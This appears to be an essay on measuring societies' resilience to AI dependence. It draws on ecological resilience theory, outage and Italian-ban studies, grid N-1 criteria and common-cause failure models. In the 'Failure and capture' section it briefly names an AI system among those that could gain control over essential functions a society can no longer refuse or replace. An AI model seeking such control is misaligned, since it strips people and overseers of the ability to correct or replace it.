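# Resilience science and societies that depend on AI

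## What resilience means and what an AI-dependent society must withstand

Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and keep its essential functions. Engineers and psychologists used the word in their own ways, but ecologists began studying resilience as a property of whole systems in the 1970s, asking, for example, why a fishery that had yielded steadily for forty years could collapse in about ten. Researchers have since applied the idea to farms, cities, banks and governments.

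While things run well in a society that hands part of its work to AI systems, nobody can easily tell how it would cope if the AI stopped, gave wrong answers, or came under the control of someone the society could not refuse. Resilience science has four concepts that might help measure this: redundancy, modularity, slow variables and early warning signals. Ecologists have had mixed success measuring them even in lakes and grasslands, so it is unclear how useful they will be for societies that depend on AI.

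### Two kinds of resilience

The idea of resilience comes from the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. His paper *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) separated two properties that ecologists had conflated. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist. A system can be resilient without being stable. For example, the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats fir trees in eastern Canada, is very rare for decades, then breaks out and kills most of the mature fir. By 1973, six outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s. The budworm population is very unstable, but its outbreaks stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and the forest as a whole persists.

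From 1898 to 1940, the annual catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan hovered around six million pounds. It rose for four years and then fell almost to nothing by the 1950s. The trigger was probably the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread after the Welland Canal was built, though there were very few lampreys at the time. In Holling's reading, decades of fishing had left the trout unable to withstand another loss, and something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. He reconstructed this after the fact, since nobody had measured the trout's resilience in 1940 and the catch records showed no obvious sign of trouble.

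The usual picture of resilience is a ball in a landscape of hollows. The ball's position is the present state of the system. Each hollow is a regime, a way of working that the system's own feedbacks hold in place. The ridge between two hollows is a threshold, and a disturbance is a push. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a push over the ridge sends it into the next hollow, where it stays even after the pushing stops. The landscape can also change. If a hollow grows shallower over the years, a push that was once harmless can send the ball over the ridge.

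Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, named the two things one might measure in this picture. Engineering resilience is how fast the system returns to its earlier state. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can take before it shifts to a different regime. A simple model population shows how far apart they can lie. Let *x* be the number of fish, *K* the number the lake supports, *A* the number below which too few fish find mates, and *r* a growth rate:

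$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,x\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right)\left(\frac{x}{A}-1\right)$$

The population returns to *K* if it starts above *A* and dies out if it starts below. The engineering resilience is the rate at which a small loss fades near *K*, *r*(*K*/*A* − 1). The ecological resilience is the distance *K* − *A*. With *K* = 100, *A* = 40 and *r* = 0.2 a year, small losses fade at 0.3 a year. Doubling *r* makes the fish recover twice as fast but doesn't move the threshold. A shock that removes 65 fish leaves 35, and both populations die out, the fast one sooner. Someone who had seen only small shocks would have thought the fast population was safer. Recovery curves, which plot how quickly a service comes back after an interruption, can mislead in the same way.

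Holling worried that managers who pursue short-term yields reduce the amount of disturbance a system can absorb. In the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed hard and then moved on, which maintained a mixture of productive grasses and deep-rooted, drought-resistant ones. Ranchers replaced this intermittent grazing with a steady, moderate number of cattle. The productive grasses took over and the land yielded more for a while, but a drought could then turn it to shrubs. Spraying forests against budworm had a similar effect. In the 1950s and 1960s it protected the Canadian pulp industry, which built more mills, while the forest became larger and more uniform, leaving more food for the next outbreak.

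The mills are the part of this story that applies most naturally to AI. When a support works well, people build on it, and they learn little from its everyday performance about the harm that losing it would do. For AI this is a hypothesis that needs its own evidence, and Holling himself raised a counterexample. Birds and mammals keep their body temperature in a narrow band close to the lethal limit. They can survive a body temperature range of about 20 degrees Celsius, compared with 40 for land animals that do not regulate it. By Holling's own measure they are less resilient, yet they are among the great successes of evolution. Tight control can evidently last if the control mechanism is dependable enough.

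Holling's 1973 paper proposed measuring resilience by the area of the basin and the height of the lowest point on its rim. He added that both measures require an immense amount of knowledge about a system, which researchers will seldom have. The US Geological Survey describes the same difficulty in practice in *Ecological resilience* (2016), noting that people can often see that a system has shifted but struggle to predict when it will.

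### Resilience of what, to what

A claim like "the economy is resilient" is too vague to check. In *From Metaphor to Measurement*, Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001) argued that anyone who wants to measure resilience must first answer the question "resilience of what to what?" They compared lakes in the American Midwest with sheep country in Australia and found that resilience in both places depended on the state, the shock and the period they considered. A lake choked with algae can be as resilient as a clear one, and they note that dictatorships can also be highly resilient. Iron axes helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest, until so little forest remained that fallow land no longer recovered its fertility. A region may survive drought only because the state ships in supplies, and if enough regions need supplies at once, the state's own resilience may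 be at risk.

An institution that can withstand one kind of AI failure may not withstand another. A hospital may cope well when its X-ray software goes down for two hours, because the radiologists read the images themselves. That does not show it would cope if the software ran smoothly for a year but missed one kind of tumour.

Carpenter and colleagues point out that how hard a push a system can take depends on both the width of its basin, which is a distance, and its resistance, which is the force needed to move it a given distance. Suppose system A is 60 units from its threshold and each unit of force moves it one unit. System B is only 40 units from its threshold, but each unit of force moves it half a unit. A crosses its threshold at a force of 60 and B at 80, so B withstands a harder push even though its narrower basin makes it less resilient. An office that runs its AI jobs overnight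 has this kind of resistance to a short daytime outage, regardless of how it would cope with a long one.

Specified resilience is the capacity of a particular function to withstand a particular shock. General resilience is the capacity to cope with shocks of all kinds, including unforeseen ones, and work on specified resilience can damage it. *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, a collection of readings, gives the example of European travel. Years of improvement had gone into flying, and less into ground and water transport, when ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded flights in 2010. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Engineers had built sea walls for a wave of at most 5.7 metres, but the tsunami was 14 metres high. The backup diesel generators also failed because their designers had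 chosen where to put them on the assumption that the walls would hold.

That 2012 paper lists nine conditions that favour general resilience: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness (small units of government inside larger ones), monitoring, leadership and trust. For each, it gives questions to ask, such as whether parts of the system are insulated enough to stop a shock from spreading. It gives no quantities and acknowledges that such a broad goal makes specific steps hard to define. This seems to be a real limit, because any measure of resilience has to be for a particular shock. Measurable criteria will therefore mostly concern specified resilience, and a society could meet all of them and still fail under a shock they didn't cover.

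The four concepts are general enough to apply to many shocks and concrete enough that they might be measured. In *Toward Principles for Enhancing the Resilience of Ecosystem Services*, Biggs, Schlüter and colleagues (2012) reviewed the literature, debated candidate principles in a mock court, surveyed experts and settled on seven.

- **Redundancy**, having more than one component able to perform the same function, belongs to their first principle, together with diversity. They stress that spare components help most when they react differently to the same disturbance.
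- **Modularity**, the degree to which a network divides into groups with many links inside and few between, falls under their second principle, on managing connections.
- **Slow variables** are their third principle. These are quantities that change gradually and determine how much disturbance the faster parts can take, as phosphorus in the mud does for a lake.
- **Early warning signals** get only a mention under the third principle, as a promising tool for monitoring. They are statistical changes, such as rising variance, that researchers expect before some critical transitions, the abrupt shifts that follow when a system crosses a threshold.

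The other four principles concern how people govern a system, for instance by learning from experiments and spreading authority across several centres. Biggs and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know exactly how redundancy affects resilience and had found few field studies of the effect of connections. They also noted that practical experience with slow variables was mostly limited to some well-studied cases such as lakes. A summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, *A matter of principle* (2012), quotes their call for better measures to evaluate success.

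### Failure and capture

AI dependence is the extent to which a society's functions would fail or degrade if the AI it uses were withdrawn or went wrong. Frequent use does not always mean high dependence. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes every day depends on it very little, while a clinic that consults a model twice a week depends on it a great deal if its staff can no longer make the judgement themselves.

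The outages of 3 September 2026 show how quickly use of AI has grown, though one can infer little from that growth. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all went down that day, as Schoon (2026) reported at the time in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*. According to Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT, and users in India filed another 2,800. None of these services was open to the public before the end of November 2022, yet in under four years an interruption of a few hours had become international news.

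The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), lists Google's Gemini as a fourth affected service and gives the times of the disruptions. Anthropic's models slowed sharply at 15:23 Slovenian time. The company identified the problem within fifteen minutes but did not have a fix in place until 18:16. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, faltered at 16:43 and were fully back at 18:55. Monitor also remarks, with some surprise, that the world did not stop. This could mean that dependence is still shallow, or equally that most work can wait three hours and a three-week outage would look quite different. Complaint counts cannot settle which reading is right, because they measure how many people reported a problem, not what work went undone.

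Failure here means that the AI a function relies on has an outage, is withdrawn by a company or government, or gives wrong results. Wrong results are the hardest to notice, because the service stays up and nobody has a reason to complain. If many organisations rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once.

Capture is a different kind of disturbance, in which a company, a government, a faction or an AI system gains control over functions a society cannot do without, and the society can no longer refuse or replace it. Hospitals and payment systems may run better than before, with excellent uptime by any measure. In the ball picture, failure is a push, while capture moves the ball into another hollow whose sides then keep it there. The system is still resilient, but its resilience now helps keep the captor in control, which is why the remark about dictatorships matters.

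Precautions against outages can make capture more likely. A government that fears outages might move all its work to the most reliable supplier under a long contract. Outages would become rarer, but the supplier would gain a position that makes capture possible. The market already tends toward this kind of concentration. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) observe that a few frontier models dominate the field and urge governments to treat AI as infrastructure in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a German assessment mainly about environmental harm.

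### What a measurable criterion needs

A concept gives a society a usable criterion if it meets three conditions. People can measure the quantity it describes before a shock arrives, some level of that quantity counts as enough, and systems that met that level have fared better than systems that did not. The September complaint counts fail the first condition. Holling's basin area would meet it in principle but usually fails in practice.

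Electricity grids have a criterion that does well on all three. Engineers call it N−1: a grid with N components in service must keep working, with no line overloaded, after losing any single one of them. For power lines, a standard approximation is

$$\left| f_l + d_{lk}\, f_k \right| \le F_l \quad \text{for every line } l \text{ and every lost line } k \ne l$$

where *f* is the power now flowing on a line, *d<sub>lk</sub>* is the share of line *k*'s flow that shifts onto line *l* when *k* fails, and *F* is the most a line can safely carry. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, feed a city. If each carries 60, losing one puts 120 on the other, and the grid fails the test. If each carries 50, it passes. The two lines can therefore deliver 100 megawatts safely, half of what they could carry together.

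Operators measure this in advance by simulating the loss of each important component repeatedly throughout the day. The standard for what counts as enough is also clear: the system must withstand the loss of any one of these components. Engineers and regulators chose that standard, and physics doesn't determine that the number should be one rather than two. Guarding against every pair would cost much more, and planners reserve stricter tests for particular combinations.

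The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, is good evidence on prediction. Investigators for the two governments found that the grid met the criterion of being able to survive any single loss until 15:05, when a high-voltage line in Ohio touched a tree and shut down. The local operators, whose alarm software had failed, did not bring the grid back to a safe state within the thirty minutes the rules allowed. More lines failed, and about an hour after the first one the collapse began to spread. The danger lay in the period when the grid no longer met the criterion and nobody had acted on it.

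Grid engineers have a list of every component, know the physics that moves power from one line to another, and see lines fail often enough to check their models. Someone studying AI dependence lacks these advantages, and few organisations could list every function that relies on a given AI model. N−1 also protects against only one loss at a time, which is a bigger problem for AI than for power lines. A firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its fallback would have satisfied a single-loss rule on paper, but both services had problems from 16:43 to 18:16 on 3 September.

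## Measuring dependence by what happens when AI is withdrawn

One way to learn how much a function depends on AI is to remove the AI and see how the function performs. Few organisations will try that on important work, but outages have interrupted access to AI many times since 2023, as did a four-week ban in Italy. Economists have treated these interruptions as experiments. Comparing a short, severe disruption with a long, mild one requires a common measure, which earthquake engineers developed more than twenty years ago.

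### The recovery curve

Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted how well a system such as a water network performs, *Q*(*t*), as a percentage of its normal level. *Q* stands at 100 before the earthquake, drops at time *t*<sub>0</sub> and climbs back to 100 by time *t*<sub>1</sub>. The loss is the area between the curve and the 100 line:

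$$\text{Loss} = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[100 - Q(t)\right] dt$$

The unit of lost output is the percent-hour, and 100 percent-hours equal one hour of complete standstill. Suppose a benefits office loses its AI, falls to 40% of normal output and recovers in a straight line over 10 hours. The lost output forms a triangle on a graph, with an area of 60 × 10 / 2 = 300 percent-hours. Another office falls only to 70% but takes 40 hours to recover, so it loses 30 × 40 / 2 = 600 percent-hours, twice as much despite the smaller drop.

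Real recoveries often start fast and slow down near the end. If the shortfall begins at *D* and fades at a constant proportional rate *λ*, the area is *D*/*λ*, so a shortfall of 60 points fading at 0.2 an hour also gives an area of 300. The rate *λ* is engineering resilience, the speed of return. Both this rate and the recovery curve assume that the system returns to its original level. If *Q* settles at 80 for good, the area grows without limit, and the result depends on when measurement stops.

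For AI dependence, the curve has to describe the function that depends on AI, not the AI service. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, by Chu, Talluri and colleagues, presents failure and recovery data for eight AI services from three providers. Such data show how long a service was down, but a clinic that uses the service might lose nothing during the outage because staff have other work, or it might spend the next two days catching up.

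The 100 line also represents normal output with AI, so a drop below it doesn't show whether output is lower than before AI was adopted. Suppose an office handled 80 cases an hour before it bought an AI system and handles 100 now. If an outage cuts output to 80, the office has lost only what the AI added. If output falls to 60, the office is worse off than before the purchase, perhaps because it let staff go. Researchers who study outages usually see the drop but have no record of the earlier 80.

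Recovery can also be measured in whole societies. In *Resilience of Countries to COVID-19 Correlated with Trust*, Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer (2022) measured how fast daily COVID-19 cases and deaths per head fell from their peaks in more than 150 countries. The rates varied about 40-fold for cases and 25-fold for deaths. Countries whose people trusted one another tended to recover faster, as did countries whose governments tightened restrictions when a wave arrived. Where governments kept strict rules constantly in place, trust tended to be lower and recovery slower. Every country in which more than 40% of people agreed that "most people can be trusted" brought new cases and deaths down almost completely, though several less trusting countries did too.

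Trust is attractive to measure because surveys can record it before a shock. But a correlation across countries does not show whether trust improved recovery or only accompanied whatever did. Recovery rates also tended to worsen as the pandemic went on, so a country's performance in one wave did not reliably predict its performance in the next.

### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock exchanges log the time of every trade, so researchers can match trading activity to an outage minute by minute. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume in US shares fell significantly while ChatGPT was down. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, reports that they identified eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to about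 four hours. Volume dropped by roughly 10% of its average level. Ordinary daily patterns are unlikely to explain the drop because the outages came on different days and at different times, and the team searched the news to check that no other service had failed at the same time. Lin compares the drop with earlier research on power cuts, which found that when 0.5% of US electricity customers lost power, trading fell by 3% to 7% on the first full day.

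The drop began about half an hour into an outage. The team infer that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of information, since people who placed orders through it would have stopped at once. The drop was also steeper for companies that had published news that day, which fits this explanation. Because of the delay, someone who studied only twenty-minute outages would have found no dependence.

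It is unclear whether the stock market works worse without ChatGPT. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, comparing trading in 2,340 US stocks during each five-minute interval with the same minutes on the previous five trading days. Trading by small investors fell by 5.6%. Volatility fell by 9%, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly, making shares cheaper to trade. Small investors disagreed with each other more, and the prices of different stocks moved together less. The paper concludes that ChatGPT had been giving many people similar views, which made them overreact together. However, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, a working paper that also uses ChatGPT outages, presents evidence that prices absorbed new information more slowly during them.

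An outage therefore counts as a loss if *Q* is trading volume and as an improvement if *Q* is calm. Drawing the curve requires first deciding which function of a stock market is essential, and none of this research settles that.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy, after the country's data protection authority found that it broke privacy law. The company restored access on 28 April. The order makes an unusually good natural experiment because it surprised the markets and was unrelated to the state of the economy. The interruption also lasted weeks, whereas outages last hours.

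In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or speed up, and compared them with European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry. During the four weeks when ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, shares in the more exposed Italian firms underperformed those in the less exposed ones by around 9%. The effect was larger for smaller and younger firms. To check whether the exposed firms were sensitive to any bad news about Italy, the team ran the same test on the day in 2022 when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook on Italian government debt to negative, and found no similar effect.

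A 9% gap in share prices does not mean that output fell by 9%, because share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, and the ban changed their view of Italian regulation as well as of firms' work that April. The exposed firms' shares did not rebound notably in the two months after ChatGPT came back. On a recovery curve this would look like a failure to recover, but Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence and feared more rules. They also found no significant change in the value of the Italian stock market as a whole.

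Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' evidence on financial analysts comes closer to measuring work. During the ban, analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian company. The later journal version of the paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also reports that the analysts' writing contained less detectable AI-generated text during the ban. This check is useful because the ban could not show the effect of losing AI if everyone had ignored it.

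The effect on programmers was less clear. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracked whether more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, did any productive work each day in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the ban, the chance of activity in Italy rose by about 5% relative to the other countries. The whole rise came from less experienced users, whose chance of activity increased by about 10% and whose work improved in quality. Experienced users showed no systematic change in overall output, though over a longer window they closed fewer issues (the reported bugs and requests attached to a project). An earlier version of the study had instead found that coding dipped, then recovered after a few days as programmers found ways around the ban.

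Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban with data from the same website and found nearly the opposite. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. When Italians lost access, their productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most productivity, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners gained.

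The two windows differ in length, which probably explains much of this. Software takes weeks to design, write and test, so output in the first days of a ban mostly comes from people finishing or tidying up work they had already begun. The control countries and measures of output also differ. To explain why losing ChatGPT could have helped beginners in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. If that was the cause, the effect is specific to the tools of that year.

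### Newer evidence from traders and office workers

More recent data come from people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain. These programs profit from price gaps between exchanges, trading just ahead of other people's orders, or seizing the collateral behind bad loans. The blockchain records the release of each new program and every trade it makes, so researchers can observe the development of software separately from its operation. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, combined these records with a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and computing services.

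On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. Over the next three days it was 82%, 66% and 123%. Added up as a recovery curve, the three shortfalls minus the final day's surplus give a net loss of about 62% of a normal day's releases, from an outage that lasted a third of a day. The estimate is rough. Wu's margin of error runs from almost no loss to about 1.2 days of releases, and the rebound on the last day could be chance.

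Programs already in operation kept trading during outages, and trades that exploit price gaps ran at 99% of their normal rate. Traders also kept releasing contracts unrelated to trading at close to the usual rate, so a general internet problem is unlikely to explain the fall. However, seizures of collateral ran at between a quarter and a half of their usual rate, depending on the sample, which might mean that some live operations did depend on AI. But seizures come in bursts when prices move, and Wu leaves the question open.

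The people in this market seem to depend on AI to make tools but hardly at all to use them. Anyone who checked whether trading continued would have concluded that the market did not depend on AI. The delay in new programs would have become a problem only if the old ones had needed urgent repair.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent chatbot users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without chatbots for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower quality in their writing and found ordinary web searches laborious. One programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some turned to colleagues and found them more helpful than the chatbot. Several said they understood their own work better and felt more ownership of it.

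The study had ten volunteers and no comparison group, so it cannot show how common these reactions are. It probably also missed the times when people depend on AI most, because participants could choose a convenient week. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

### Why the results differ

Most of this research averages over users and non-users alike, because nobody can see which traders or programmers had a chatbot open. Roughly, the fall that a researcher observes is

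$$\text{observed fall} = u\,(1-s)\,d$$

where *u* is the share of the activity that relies on the AI, *s* is the share of those users who switch to something else, and *d* is how much the remaining users lose. Take a 10% fall with nobody switching. It could mean that half the activity uses AI and loses 20% without it, or that an eighth uses AI and loses 80%. In the second case most people have nothing to fear from an outage and a minority can barely work, and that minority may be the people who run something important.

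Switching is the easiest of these quantities to investigate. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic (March 2026) of how share prices respond to news while ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is down. Using data from March 2023 to November 2025, they separate severe outages at one provider from outages at several. Any difference in how markets react in the two cases would give an idea of how much people rely on switching. Italian internet users in 2023 could also regain access with software that disguises a user's location, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that they did.

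The effect of withdrawing AI also depends on what people have learned from it. Bonabi and colleagues treat the fall in output during the ban as the size of the gain from having ChatGPT, which is right only if the gain disappears with the tool. But Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, evidently because they had learned its methods. A programmer who pastes in code without reading it learns less, so the same outage can greatly reduce output in one occupation and have no effect in another.

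The age of the studies may matter most. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it and no more than nine months old in the outages that Cheng and colleagues studied. It had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Kreitmeir and Raschky, and 700 million by the middle of 2025, according to He. In 2023 people typed questions into a chat window and copied out the answers, but by 2026 many gave AI agents long tasks, and companies were connecting the models to their own files and systems. The studies from 2023 still show well how to use an interruption as an experiment, but their percentages measure dependence when it was just beginning. Wu's data, which run to October 2026, are the closest to current conditions, but they cover one small and technically skilled group.

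### Counting the outages

Interruptions are also becoming more frequent, at least by one count. The network-testing firm Ookla analysed user reports of outages on the website Downdetector from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a severe day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Four services over 90 days make 360 service-days, so about one in seven was severe in that last quarter.

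Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 severe days, and part of that must come from the way Ookla counted. Claude drew almost no reports until July 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period. Suppose one user in a thousand complains on an ordinary day. A service gets 10 complaints when it has 10,000 users and 200 when it has 200,000. If its median over the whole period is 15, an ordinary day late in the period passes the mark of 150, although the service is as reliable as before. ChatGPT was already large in early 2025, so its problems had to be much worse for a day to count as severe. It had only two severe days in early 2026, but it accounts for four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. The three services other than Claude had 12 severe days in early 2026. If none of the six a year earlier was Claude's, which seems likely,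 their total doubled, while the total for all four services rose from six to 51.

Wu's registry draws mainly on providers' official status pages and covers January 2025 to October 2026. It lists 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day. Anthropic's were shorter on average, and a count of bad days would not show that the total durations were nearly equal, at 838 hours for Anthropic and 887 for OpenAI. At least one of the registry's 17 model makers was having such a disruption in about one hour out of seven.

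An advantage of user reports over official records is that the company does not control them. The technology site Notebookcheck warns that providers maintain their own status pages, which often lag behind what users are seeing. But the number of complaints rises with the number of users and with news coverage, and programs that call a model automatically do not file any. As AI moves from chat windows into background processes, Downdetector will miss a growing share of the harm.

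### Long outages and thresholds

Even with perfect records, short interruptions are a poor guide to long ones. Suppose an office receives 80 cases an hour and can handle 100 with AI and 60 without. In a three-hour outage the backlog grows to 60 cases, and once the AI returns the staff clear it in three hours. After nine hours the backlog is 180, and it takes nine hours to clear. Suppose also that when the backlog passes 200, people start calling to ask about their cases, and answering them takes as much work as handling 30 cases an hour. When the AI returns after a twelve-hour outage, the office can handle only 70 cases an hour while 80 arrive, so the backlog keeps growing even though the AI is working perfectly.

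The office has a threshold at ten hours. It recovers from any shorter outage in an orderly, predictable way, so the staff could go through fifty three-hour outages without seeing any sign of the threshold. Holling's lake trout collapsed with as little warning.

Long outages could also be milder than short ones suggest. People find substitutes, relearn old methods and drop tasks that nobody misses. One participant in the Korean diary study thought that after a year without chatbots, people would talk to each other more. Some losses grow with delay and others shrink as people adapt, so one cannot estimate the losses from a week-long outage by multiplying those from a three-hour outage by 56.

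Real events provide few good tests of this. The simultaneous outage of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok lasted less than four hours, according to the incident records in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The Italian ban lasted four weeks, but it came early, did not cover other countries or tools, and could be worked around.

The recovery curve's main strength as a criterion is that it can be measured. Any organisation that logs its output can calculate the loss from each past outage, which gives some indication of the loss to expect from another of similar length. But nobody in this literature proposes how many percent-hours a hospital or a tax authority may lose, and the limit would have to differ between them. Nor has any of these researchers tested whether organisations that recover quickly from short outages also do better in long ones. Testing this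 would require a long outage, or a deliberate withdrawal lasting weeks, in organisations whose earlier recoveries had already been measured.

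## Redundancy and whether the backups fail together

An organisation that cannot find out how it would cope with a long outage can try to avoid one by keeping a second AI system in reserve. This redundancy helps only to the extent that the two systems fail at different times and in different ways, and the organisation cannot tell from a list of suppliers whether they will.

### Spares that react differently

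In *Response Diversity, Ecosystem Change, and Resilience*, Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003) argued that the number of species doing a job is a poor guide to whether the job will continue after a shock. They emphasized response diversity, the differences in how components that do the same job react to the same disturbance. Ten grass species that hold soil in place give no protection against drought if they all die at the same level of dryness, whereas two could give a good deal of protection if one of them survives.

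Jamaica's coral reefs are a well-known case. Coral needs animals to graze the seaweed that would otherwise smother it. Fishing had removed most of the large plant-eating fish by the 1970s, but a species of sea urchin that nobody fished kept grazing, and the reefs looked healthy. In 1983 a disease killed almost all the urchins. Hughes (1994), in *Catastrophes, Phase Shifts, and Large-Scale Degradation of a Caribbean Coral Reef*, found that coral cover fell from more than 50% in the late 1970s to less than 5%. A hurricane in 1980 caused part of the loss. The urchins had protected the reefs from the effects of overfishing because they responded to it differently from the fish. But with so few of these fish left, the reefs had no other grazer to replace the urchins, and the coral's healthy appearance hid this.

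Yachi and Loreau (1999) turned this idea into a mathematical model, which they called the insurance hypothesis. Extra species steady an ecosystem's total output, and they also raise its average, because the species that suit the current conditions take over the work. Both effects weaken as the species rise and fall together. A textbook formula gives the logic of the steadying effect. If *n* species each have variance *σ*² and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average is

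$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Ten species cut the variance to a tenth if they are uncorrelated, but only to 55% if their correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand species could not cut it below half.

### The common-cause formula

Common-cause failure is several components failing together because of something they share. Nuclear engineers had to put a number on it in the 1970s. Reactors had several pumps and generators for the same job, and calculations that treated them as independent gave implausibly tiny chances of losing them all. The simplest repair is the beta-factor model. Let *p* be the share of time a component is down, and *β* the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause and therefore take out the backup too. Then

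$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

The *βp* part covers shared failures, and the squared part is the chance that two unrelated failures happen to overlap.

Suppose an AI service is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. With an equally good and fully independent backup, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 0.9 hours a year. If *β* is 10%, a figure reactor analysts have often used when they lacked better data, both are down about 9.5 hours a year, nearly all of it from shared failures. The table extends the calculation to a third service, assuming a shared cause disables all three.

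| Share of failures with a common cause (*β*) | Hours a year with two services both down | Hours a year with three services all down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 18.1 | 17.5 |

When *β* is 10%, adding a third supplier prevents about 40 minutes of downtime a year, while halving *β* prevents more than four hours. A buyer who already has two suppliers should probably spend any extra money on finding out what they share.

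### The outages of 3 September 2026

The day ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down is the obvious place to look for a shared cause. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, remarked that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Grok's failure began at 13:30 UTC, about seven minutes after Claude's, and ChatGPT's began more than an hour later.

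The three companies gave different explanations, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue. OpenAI described a routing error, which it fixed at 15:17, and then recorded a second period of errors. SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

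SpaceX rents computing power to its competitors. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's report that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for one entire SpaceX data centre. About a week after the outages, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, in an article by 杨, *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, relayed a report from the technology publication The Information that construction work had accidentally hit a power line serving the Memphis site. SpaceX said that this took some Grok models offline and also affected customers who rent its computers, including Anthropic and Google.

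Nobody has shown a common cause for all three outages. For Claude and Grok, the seven-minute gap and SpaceX's statement make a shared power failure likely, although Anthropic did not name the infrastructure that failed. ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the others. It began 80 minutes later, OpenAI traced it to its own routing, and CircleID notes that the cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon and the network firm Cloudflare had reported no major incident. Users who had lost Claude or Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and added to its load, but there is no evidence that this caused the errors. Users also complained about Google's Gemini that day, but Google acknowledged no fault and its service history showed none.

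Two providers can also have problems at the same time by chance, more often than one might expect. In Wu's registry, Anthropic and OpenAI each had problems for a little over 5% of the roughly 16,000 hours it covers. If these problems were independent, they would still have overlapped for about 46 hours, or about two hours a month. Comparing the actual overlap with that figure would give a rough estimate of *β*. An overlap of 100 hours would put *β* near 7%. Part of any excess would come from demand, since both services are busiest during American working hours and a busy service is more likely to fail.

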